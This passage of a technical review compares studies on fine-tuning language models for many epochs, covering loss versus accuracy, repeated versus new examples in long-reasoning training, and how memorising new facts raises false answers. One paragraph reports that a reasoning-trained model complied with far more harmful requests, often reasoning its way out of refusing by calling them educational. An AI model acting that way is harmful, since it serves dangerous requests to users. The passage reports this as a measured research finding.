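O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a larger dataset allows more epochs before the validation loss rises. They trained the two larger models with LoRA on 10,000 and 15,000 examples for 1, 2 and 4 epochs, on every task except support. In all 12 combinations of model, task and dataset size, four epochs gave a higher validation loss than the better of one and two. For five of the six pairs of model and task, the lowest loss came from two epochs on 15,000 examples.

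With datasets of this size, the rise in loss seems to depend mainly on how many times the model has seen each example. The number of updates, which explained much of why BERT classifiers needed more epochs on small datasets, doesn't explain this result. With a batch size of 8, two epochs take 1,250 updates on 5,000 examples and 3,750 on 15,000, yet the loss started rising at roughly the same epoch. Response length also made little difference. The loss reached its minimum by about two epochs on both the support dataset and the docs dataset, which has about 18 times as many response tokens.

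New examples were more useful than repeated ones. One epoch on 10,000 examples involves as many updates as two epochs on 5,000, and at matched budgets like this the larger dataset gave a lower validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average, but some of this improvement may come from additional training because the budgets didn't match. The runs on 10,000 examples made 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 example passes, and those on 15,000 made 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000.

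The evidence on task quality in this follow-up is weak. The team scored each model on only 50 examples of its task, and the scores sometimes peaked at four epochs. If a model passes 80% of the time, a sample of 50 has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. The IFEval scores, from 50 prompts each, are also noisy but more consistent, falling between one and four epochs in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 0.15 on average.

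Based on these results, O'Neill and colleagues recommend adding examples and keeping the number of epochs near two. This advice is well supported if more examples are available or the model has to keep its general abilities. But the experiments give no strong reason to stop at two epochs for a developer who can't get more data and cares only about one task.

### Longer runs on other tasks

Some of the clearest disagreements between loss and performance come from agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks by issuing commands or using tools. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated environment. Validation loss typically reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, but the agent's success rate could keep improving until much later, even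 on tasks harder than those in the training data.

That last result contrasts with the mathematics models of Ruan and colleagues, which did slightly worse on less familiar tests after long training. Still, the improvement was uneven. The success rate sometimes dropped sharply at a late checkpoint, so simply keeping the last checkpoint of a long run would have been risky.

*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that models with similar loss curves can need different amounts of training. The researchers fine-tuned one agent on each of three edited versions of their training data, for four epochs (1,396 updates). In all three runs, validation loss was lowest near update 600, about 1.7 epochs in. One agent's average accuracy on four benchmarks was also highest there, but the other two agents were most accurate at the end of training.

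Their accuracy was still climbing at that point, so the experiment doesn't show where it would have peaked. The researchers decided against longer runs because of the cost of testing more checkpoints and because the rising validation loss suggested a risk of overfitting. This problem is common in the literature, since researchers who use loss to decide how long to train can't find out whether their models would have improved further.

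A larger dataset gave a more moderate result. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a model with about 1 billion weights on 100,000 examples for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 epochs. The model's scores on problems similar to the training data rose until about eight epochs and then levelled off.

The researchers also tested adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. In this stage, the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the successful ones. Reinforcement learning helped less after many epochs of fine-tuning, which the researchers took as a reason not to fine-tune for too long. A smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean a worse final model, since a model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve. For a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning, the score after that stage matters more than the score after fine-tuning.

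### When stopping by loss worked

In some experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was also a good choice by other measures. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write five different programs for each problem in two coding benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, then fine-tuned it on these programs without checking whether they worked. They wanted to make the model's attempts more varied, so they mainly measured pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem succeeds.

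| Epoch | Validation loss, HumanEval+ | pass@100, HumanEval+ | pass@100, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 0.389 | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 0.444 | 95.5% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 0.501 | – | – |

On HumanEval+, validation loss and pass@100 were both best at epoch 2. On MBPP+, validation loss was lowest at epoch 1, and epochs 1 and 2 tied for the best pass@100. Three epochs, the conventional choice, gave the lowest pass@100 on both benchmarks.

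The differences are small. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the gap between 96.3% and 95.5% is about one problem. On MBPP+, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of epoch 2 over epoch 3 runs from 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. These results support stopping early but are not enough to establish it as a general rule.

There are two plausible reasons why loss was a better guide here than in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues. First, some of the training programs were wrong, so copying them more closely would not necessarily help. Second, pass@100 depends heavily on solutions that the model rarely produces. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

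$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model becomes too confident in a wrong approach to a hard problem, and its success rate on a single attempt, $p$, falls from 2% to 0.5%. That is a drop of only 1.5 percentage points, but pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, falls from 87% to 39%.

When Fithian and colleagues trained on only half of the problems, the best epoch by validation loss moved from 2 to 3 on HumanEval+ and from 1 to 2 on MBPP+. The full HumanEval+ dataset has only 820 examples, or about 50 updates per epoch, so the number of updates probably still mattered here, as it did with BERT. The steady two-epoch minimum that O'Neill and colleagues found with 5,000 examples or more may not hold for datasets this small.

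An older study looked at a task where the probabilities themselves are the goal. Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024), in *LABOR-LLM*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on career histories from three US surveys so that it could estimate the probability of each of 335 possible next occupations. Validation loss began to rise after four to five epochs. They trained separate models for 5, 6, 8 and 10 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. These are the perplexities on test data, where lower is better:

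| Length of run | PSID81 survey | NLSY79 survey | NLSY97 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs | 8.083 | 8.208 | 6.194 |
| 6 epochs | 8.122 | 8.223 | 6.214 |
| 8 epochs | 8.098 | 8.190 | 6.191 |
| 10 epochs | 8.143 | 8.240 | 6.217 |

A perplexity of about 8 means that the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely occupations. The scores within each column differ by at most 0.06, which is less than their standard errors (0.096 to 0.147), so longer runs brought no noticeable gain.

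The table doesn't show what happens to a model after ten epochs, because Athey and colleagues could use an earlier checkpoint from every run. The comparison may also slightly favour the shorter runs, because the learning rate fell linearly to zero over each run and had fallen only about halfway by the middle of the ten-epoch run. Stopping by loss still makes sense for this task, since economists would use the probabilities in further calculations.

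### Why accuracy can rise along with loss

In the earlier example with ten questions, the average loss rose because the model became very confident in one wrong answer. With a text-generating model, the loss can also rise on questions that the model answers correctly. The listed answers to a multiple-choice question are only a few of the texts the model could produce, so it can give less probability to every listed answer and still become better at telling the right one from the others.

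Suppose that a model scores each option by its negative log-probability, $\ell$, and picks the option with the lowest value. What decides its choice is the gap

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}}.$$

If the right option has a loss of 2.0 and the wrong one 2.5, the gap is 0.5. After more training, the losses might be 2.6 and 3.5. The loss on the right option has risen by 30%, but the gap has grown to 0.9. The right option's share of the two options' combined probability has risen from 62% to 71%.

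Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, measured this gap while training an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion weights for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens. After the validation loss began to rise, the losses on both the right and the wrong options increased, but those on the wrong options increased more, so the average gap kept widening. In these experiments, accuracy on multiple-choice tests also often kept improving after the validation loss began to rise. The wider average gap alone didn't guarantee this, since it could have come from questions the model already got right.

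This was pretraining from random weights, so it shows that the mechanism is real but can't be used to determine how many epochs of fine-tuning are safe. Further training can also eventually reduce quality. When Ni and colleagues trained models on repeated computer code, performance on programming tests typically began to worsen later than validation loss, but it did worsen. Model size may also affect overfitting differently in pretraining and fine-tuning. In Ni and colleagues' pretraining runs, larger models overfitted more on a fixed amount of data, while in O'Neill and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the smallest model overfitted most.

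Ni and colleagues suggest that in longer responses, much of the overconfidence is on tokens that don't matter to the result. Suppose a 100-token solution to a mathematics problem begins with the word "First". An early checkpoint gives this word a probability of 0.3, and each of the other 99 tokens has a loss of 0.05, so the total loss is 1.20 + 4.95 = 6.15. A later checkpoint almost always begins with "We" instead and gives "First" a probability of 0.01, but it predicts the rest of the solution better, with a loss of 0.03 per token. The total loss rises to 4.61 + 2.97 = 7.58.

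The loss has risen by 23% because the model is now more likely to open with a different word. If it can solve the problem just as well from that opening, the increase is harmless. The same increase on a digit or a minus sign could mean that the model now gets the answer wrong. Average validation loss doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to check solutions that the model writes itself.

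## Experiments on long reasoning examples: where many epochs help

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often thousands of tokens long, before answering. Developers usually start building one by fine-tuning a pretrained model on worked solutions from a stronger model, the teacher. These solutions include false starts, checks and changes of plan as well as the final answer. The strongest evidence for training well past the conventional few epochs comes from experiments that fine-tune on this kind of data.

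### Fewer examples, more passes

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed amount of training works better with new examples or repeated ones. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, all pretrained models without any instruction tuning. The examples covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general conversation, excluding any longer than 10,000 tokens.

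The experiments used nine training sets of 200 to 51,200 examples and trained for 1 to 256 epochs, with a limit of 51,200 updates per run. With a batch size of one, one epoch on 51,200 examples takes as many updates as 128 epochs on 400. Every run completed its own learning-rate schedule, which avoids comparing checkpoints taken partway through a schedule.

The three tests were GPQA, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Each model wrote 16 answers to every AIME problem and four to every GPQA question, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer. The table shows the average accuracy on the three tests for runs that used all 51,200 updates, with token accuracy on the training data in brackets.

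| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% (78.8%) | 18.9% (79.4%) | 16.2% (81.5%) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
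| 64 | 800 | 38.9% (100%) | 34.4% (100%) | 18.7% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its score by 16 epochs and then stayed level. Qwen3-8B also did best at 16 epochs but lost seven points by 128. Qwen3-4B did best at eight epochs and then lost more than half of its score, although it still scored higher at 128 epochs than after one.

Each row has twice as many epochs as the one above it and half as many examples, so the late declines could come from too much repetition or too little data. A second experiment helps to separate the two. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, with budgets of 6,400 and 25,600 updates. On 1,600 examples, going from 4 epochs to 16 raised the average score from 22.1% to 35.5%. Quadrupling the number of examples while keeping the number of epochs fixed raised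 the score by 2.7 points at one epoch, 2.0 points at four and 9.4 points at 16. New examples therefore helped much more when the model saw each one many times, and the best results needed both more examples and more repetition.

Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its accuracy after one epoch on 51,200 examples, then used that rate for every other run. This favours the one-epoch runs, which makes the gain from repetition more convincing. It also makes the declines at 64 and 128 epochs harder to interpret, since a lower rate might have suited those runs better.

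They also trained only one model per setting. The rise from one to eight epochs is large and appears at every step in all three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of a point or two near the top of each column mean little.

### Memorisation and stopping

Token accuracy on the training data depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on dataset size. Scores stopped improving at about the point where the model's top prediction was correct for nearly every training token, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using token accuracy to decide when to stop training. It is easy to compute because it needs no held-out data or generated answers.

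Their own results suggest stopping slightly before full memorisation. Qwen3-4B performed best at a token accuracy of 96.1%, and its score had fallen 3.4 points by the time token accuracy reached 99.9%. Qwen3-8B performed best at a token accuracy of 97.7%.

The right threshold may also differ between datasets. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned four models on correct solutions to the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, written either by DeepSeek-R1 or by gpt-oss-120b. Training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on the DeepSeek solutions but only to about 0.6 on the gpt-oss-120b solutions. Yet three of the models scored about 5 points lower on average when trained on the DeepSeek solutions, and the fourth scored 21 points lower. The DeepSeek solutions contained more tokens that were easy to predict, which lowered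 the loss without making the models better at mathematics. A measure of fit can therefore help to choose between epochs on one dataset but be misleading when used to compare datasets.

In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, Olmo3-7B's test accuracy rose with more epochs, even though the long runs overfitted badly by the usual standard. Training loss approached zero, validation loss rose substantially, and the model's predictions on held-out examples became more confident. A developer who chose among these runs by validation loss would therefore have picked a short, less accurate one.

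Training helped even when the solutions were wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 solutions by Qwen3-8B with right final answers and, separately, on 400 with wrong ones. The model trained on wrong answers averaged 34.2%, compared with 31.6% for the one trained on right answers. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which may be more useful to learn from.

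But that 2.6-point difference could easily be noise. A third model, trained for 16 epochs on 400 unsorted solutions from the same teacher, should have scored between the other two but averaged only 26.1%. The safer conclusion is that wrong answers did no visible harm, which suggests the model was mostly learning how to work through a problem rather than new mathematics.

Kopiczko and colleagues also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to check for forgetting. They compared many passes over 200 examples with a single pass over larger datasets, at the same number of updates. Both lowered Olmo3-7B's score, but repetition lowered it less. MMLU is a narrow check here because they scored it from the probabilities of the listed options, without having the model write anything. It would not detect the loss of instruction-following that O'Neill and colleagues found after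 many epochs.

### How much of the gain is learning to finish?

The GPQA scores suggest that the extra epochs taught the models to finish their answers. After one epoch the three models scored 11.5%, 21.6% and 13.1%, all below the 25% expected from guessing, because many of their responses were still unfinished at 30,000 tokens and so counted as wrong. Averaged over the three tests, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses after one epoch and about 89% after 32.

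Accuracy is the product of two shares:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share finished} \times \text{share correct among finished answers}.$$

For Olmo3-7B on GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues give both parts:

| Epochs | Finished | Correct, of finished answers | Correct, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

(These overall scores are 2 to 8 points higher than the main GPQA results for the same settings, another sign that small differences mean little.)

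Accuracy among finished answers barely moved, so it is tempting to attribute the whole gain to finishing. But a model is more likely to finish on an easy question, so the answers that the one-epoch model finished are probably not typical. Suppose we could make it finish the other 69.2% of its answers, and a share $q$ of them turned out to be right. Its overall accuracy would be

$$13.3\% + 69.2\% \times q.$$

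If those answers were no better than guesses, $q$ would be 25% and the score would reach 30.6%, which closes about two thirds of the gap to the 16-epoch model's 40.0%. The one-epoch model would match that score if $q$ were 39%, slightly below its accuracy on the answers it did finish. On GPQA, then, learning to finish probably explains between two thirds and all of the improvement.

We can learn little about AIME from the same method, because a guess there is almost never right. The unfinished answers could have been close to a solution or far from one. Across all three tests, dividing accuracy by the share of answers finished gives about 72% correct among finished answers after one epoch and 44% after 32. The additional finished answers, about 65% of the total, added 21.6 points of accuracy, so roughly a third of them were right. We would expect this if the one-epoch model mostly finished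 its answers on easy problems.

The reason repetition teaches a model to finish is less obvious. Every run in the first table trained on the end of a response 51,200 times, so the one-epoch models had just as much training in stopping. A possible explanation is exposure bias. The model trained only on the teacher's text, so a small mistake in its own answer can lead it to produce text unlike anything in its training data.

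Repeating the training data could matter a great deal for long answers and hardly at all for short ones. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of falling into a loop it never leaves. It would get through a 10,000-token solution only 37% of the time. If repeating the data made its next-token predictions more confident and cut that chance to 1 in 100,000, it would get through 90% of the time. For a 167-token reply, the average length in O'Neill and colleagues' customer-support task, the same change would raise the figure only from 98.3% to 99.8%.

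*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gives the same explanation for its similar finding that some overfitting improved a model's accuracy on problems that need long reasoning. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of short and long reasoning also left a 3-billion-weight model verbose, repetitive and prone to endless answers. Its developers reduced the problem by training the model to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token.

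But a low score after reasoning training doesn't always come from unfinished answers. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens, the models trained on DeepSeek's solutions still did worse than the others.

### Mathematics training and other subjects

If extra epochs mainly teach a model how to work through a problem, they should also improve its performance on subjects outside the training data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* by training models on 20,480 correct mathematics solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, then testing them on mathematics and other subjects. Their main model was Qwen3-14B, again without instruction tuning. With a batch size of 256, an epoch took 80 updates.

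They first trained for one epoch. As in earlier studies, the model got much better at mathematics and slightly better at coding and science, but worse at following instructions. They then trained for eight epochs, with three random seeds, and tested the model along the way.

| Test | Before training | Update 20 | Update 80 (1 epoch) | Update 640 (8 epochs) | Separate one-epoch run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
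| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% | 44.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% | 42.2% |
| GPQA | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% | 44.6% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% | 54.3% |

Scores outside mathematics fell sharply and then recovered. They were lowest at update 20, a quarter of the way through the first epoch, while the learning rate was still warming up. Coding and science scores had passed their starting levels by the end of that epoch, but instruction-following scores took between two and four epochs. Ren and colleagues conclude that some studies found poor transfer because they stopped training too soon.

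The last column suggests that unfinished learning-rate schedules made little difference to this comparison. The separate one-epoch run, which completed its decay, scored within about four points of the one-epoch checkpoint on every test in the table, and usually lower. Decay alone therefore can't explain why the eight-epoch model was so much better.

Response lengths moved in the opposite direction. The average GPQA answer grew from 1,000 tokens to 23,300 at update 20, then shrank to 17,000 after one epoch and 9,000 after eight. On IFEval, length peaked at 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many answers were probably cut off. Part of the dip and recovery may therefore be another case of a model learning to finish its answers.

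The model also seems to have learned to reason better. On one geometry problem, the checkpoint from update 40 got stuck on an equation and ran out of tokens. The final model made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found the error by solving the problem a second way and corrected it. This is only one example, but forcing the earlier model to stop probably wouldn't have produced the right answer.

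Ren and colleagues then tried to make the training go wrong. With 16 epochs and a decaying learning rate, scores on most tests held steady or kept rising. With a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in the run. When they also doubled the rate, performance fell broadly, even in mathematics, and the answers grew longer again. In these experiments, training for many epochs clearly hurt performance only when the learning rate stayed high.

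Longer training didn't make up for poor data. Ren and colleagues also trained on solutions to the same problems written by people, which were short, uneven in quality and sometimes missing steps. After eight epochs, the coding score had fallen from 37.5% to 20.4% and the IFEval score from 64.2% to 52.8%, with little or no recovery. This is consistent with Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that training on wrong answers did no harm, because those answers still included full working.

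Training on long solutions that showed their full working raised the AIME score to 41.7%, even though the task was Countdown, a trivial game of combining numbers to reach a target. Training on real mathematics solutions with the exploratory working removed raised it only to 17.0%.

The starting model mattered too. A 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3 given the same training ended slightly worse than it began on coding, science and mathematics, although its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. After eight epochs, its AIME answers still averaged 29,900 tokens, compared with 16,600 for the 14-billion-weight model. It seems to have learned to write at length without learning to reach a conclusion.

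The training also made the larger model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge its responses. It fully complied with 20.0% of them before training and 53.7% after eight epochs. The average across all the checkpoints in the run was 44.8%, so much of the increase came well before the last epoch. The trained model often reasoned its way out of refusing, for instance by treating the request as educational. When the researchers instead trained the model on the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning, it fully complied with 23.3% of the requests.

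### Repeats and new examples in the two settings

Ren and colleagues also found that eight epochs on 2,500 examples beat one epoch on 20,000, with 640 updates and a batch size of 32 in both cases. The scores were 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME, 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA and 63.4% against 59.8% on IFEval. This supports the result of Kopiczko and colleagues with a stronger model and without their unusual batch size of one. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that two epochs on half of the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them.

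O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite on their customers' tasks, where new examples helped more than repeated ones in every matched comparison. The two settings differ in several ways.

| | Customer tasks | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Study | O'Neill and colleagues | Kopiczko and colleagues |
| Length of responses | 167 to 3,019 tokens on average, depending on the task | Up to 10,000 tokens |
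| Starting models | Already good at following instructions | No instruction tuning |
| Typical comparison | 10,000 examples once or 5,000 twice | 51,200 examples once or 3,200 sixteen times |
| Main measure | Validation loss | Problems solved |
| Better choice | New examples | Repeated examples |

Much of the disagreement may come from the difference in measures. Validation loss also rose with repetition in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, so judging those runs by loss would have favored new examples too. O'Neill and colleagues' larger-data experiment had too few graded responses to confirm or overturn the conclusion drawn from loss. No one has yet shown that new examples give better responses than repeats on the customer tasks.

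Validation loss can still help predict how a model will respond to more training. Kang and colleagues found that eight epochs of fine-tuning gave higher scores than two, but visibly lower scores after reinforcement learning. Across fine-tuned versions of two models, they used either validation loss or accuracy after fine-tuning to predict the ranking after reinforcement learning. The rank correlations with the actual results were 0.94 and 0.90 for validation loss, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for accuracy. A developer who plans a reinforcement learning stage therefore has a reason to stop fine-tuning earlier than the fine-tuned model's scores suggest.

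The starting model probably also matters. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model that already solved 94.7% of a set of competition problems when made to reason first. One LoRA run trained on 579 of the model's own correct solutions about eight times each, and another trained on 4,480 solutions once each. Both models ended at about 95%, and on harder AIME problems they scored 69.9% and 69.5%. Repetition brought no advantage here, perhaps because the model could already carry its reasoning through to an answer.

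The harm from repetition appeared only in later training. One more epoch on everyday instructions lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 86.0% in the model trained on repeated solutions, while the other model stayed at about 95%. A third model, trained on the same 579 problems just as often but with a new solution each time, lost no accuracy. The damage thus came from repeating the texts, not from having few problems. Sheikh could avoid it by merging the LoRA weights into the model and starting a new adapter, although a harsher round of training still damaged the merged model.

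Sheikh also tested a skill that the model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The model solved 66.3% of problems after a single pass over many examples, but only 37.9% after repeated passes over few. This is one artificial task, but it suggests that repetition is better at bringing out an ability the model already has than at teaching it a new one.

### An experiment that could decide

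Sheikh's design is a good basis for testing these explanations because it separates repeated texts from repeated problems. An experiment based on it would train three groups of models for the same number of updates. The first group would train on the same solutions many times, the second on new solutions to the same problems, and the third on new problems. Each group would need its own tuned learning rate and several random seeds. The experiment would cover short customer tasks and long reasoning, and start from models with and without instruction tuning.

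The researchers would score every model twice, once on its answers as written and once after interrupting any unfinished answer and making the model give a final result. The advantage from repetition should nearly vanish in the second score if repetition mainly teaches models to finish, but survive if it improves their reasoning. On the customer tasks, grading a few hundred responses per model would show whether the higher validation loss after repetition comes with worse responses.

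They should then give every model the same further round of training and test it again. Kang and colleagues and Sheikh both found that repetition did harm that showed up only in the next stage, so the model that scores best right after fine-tuning may not be the best after further training.

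## Checkpoint studies of factual knowledge: new facts, forgetting and false answers

Whether longer training harms a model can depend on what the examples contain. A worked solution mostly shows a model how to use knowledge it already has. But an example may also state a fact that the model never learned in pretraining, such as that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County. The model can then get the answer right only by memorising it. Several studies test models at successive checkpoints to see what happens to old facts as a model memorises new ones. They describe the damage as hallucination, which usually means false statements that a model presents as fact. Most of these studies use the word more narrowly, for a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning.

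### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions. Before fine-tuning, they tested which questions the model could already answer by giving it each one in ten prompts, each beginning with four answered questions of the same kind. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable token and 16 generated by random sampling. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four groups.

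| Group | Most probable answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten prompts | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of 6,142 examples, varied the share of unknown facts, and trained the model on each set for 50 epochs, by which time it answered every training question correctly. The test questions were about different people, places and works, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The learning rate was constant, so differences between early and late checkpoints can't be due to learning-rate decay.

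The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Validation accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, or about 240 to 480 updates. By then the model answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. As it memorised the rest, accuracy on other questions fell. When half the training set was unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the best epoch and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

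Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results from all their checkpoints:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two quantities are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of the data consists of unknown facts, memorising them should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%.

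The formula can't show whether the new facts or the extra epochs caused the damage, since both increase together during a run. Training sets with only one kind of fact help separate their effects.

| Training facts | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, best epoch | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
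| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

About a third of the test questions are unknown to the model, which keeps the overall scores low. The last two columns cover only questions that the model had answered correctly with all ten prompts. After fifty epochs on well-known facts, the model still answered nearly all of these questions correctly, but after fifty epochs on unknown facts, it missed 44% of them.

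Deleting the unknown examples from the mixed training sets led to the same conclusion. The deletion made almost no difference at the best epoch, but after 50 epochs the models trained without unknown examples did better, by a larger margin when the original set had contained more of these examples.

Accuracy fell by up to 14 points on the kinds of question in the training data, and also by up to 6 points on seven kinds that were not in it. So memorising where places are can make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

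### Removing the new facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models with a sharper contrast between known and unknown facts. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it could not recall, then tested it on other facts it could recall reliably before the training.

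In the first one or two epochs the model learned to give short answers in the required format, and accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model memorised the new facts, and levelled off afterwards. When Kaplan and colleagues left the new facts out, held-out accuracy stayed stable throughout and ended at 95.8%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights ended at about 85% with the new facts and at 95% to 97% without them.

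In this setup, learning new facts causes the damage, and extra epochs without new facts do not. This may also explain why Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning models lost less general knowledge from many passes over 200 examples than from one pass over a larger set. The larger set probably contained more new facts.

The control doesn't show that long training is safe whenever the data contains no new facts. A model that already answers 99.9% of its training questions correctly has little left to learn, so later epochs probably barely change its weights. Training only on well-known facts also lowered accuracy on held-out facts that the model knew only weakly, which soon fell from about 16% to 5% and stayed there.

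### Why some new facts do more damage

A model can learn many new facts without losing much accuracy on old ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model memorised all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak after a million facts about places with realistic names, compared with about 4 points after a million facts about places with codes.

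Names between these extremes did intermediate damage. With 10,000 new facts, the fall was 10.3 points for name-like places, 7.2 points when one piece of each name was random, 3.8 points when two pieces were random, and 2.1 points for codes. The types of names that did more damage also had internal representations closer to those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

The researchers explain this with a simple model of memory. Let the vector $k_x$ be the model's internal representation of place $x$, and $u_y$ the output direction that favours answer $y$. The memory is a matrix $W$, and the score of answer $y$ for place $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. One update on a new fact, that place $j$ is in country $a$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place $h$ by

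$$\eta \,\big[u_y^\top (u_a - \bar{u}_j)\big]\,\big[k_j^\top k_h\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction for place $j$. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. If Bergadena and Milan have similar representations, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. A random code has less overlap with Milan, so the same lesson hardly affects it.

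As the model learns the new fact, $\bar{u}_j$ approaches $u_a$ and the push fades. This fits the observation that accuracy levels off instead of falling with every further epoch. The theory leaves out most of what a real network does, and the paper uses it to predict which facts will do more damage, not how much damage they will do.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues propose a remedy called self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the answer format, and freeze a copy of it as a teacher. They then train the model on known and unknown facts together, with an added penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions. In simplified form, the loss is

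$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The constant $\lambda$, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The table compares self-distillation with alternatives, using the best setting for each where several were tried.

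| Method | Old facts (held out) | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty on large weights | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier checkpoint | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
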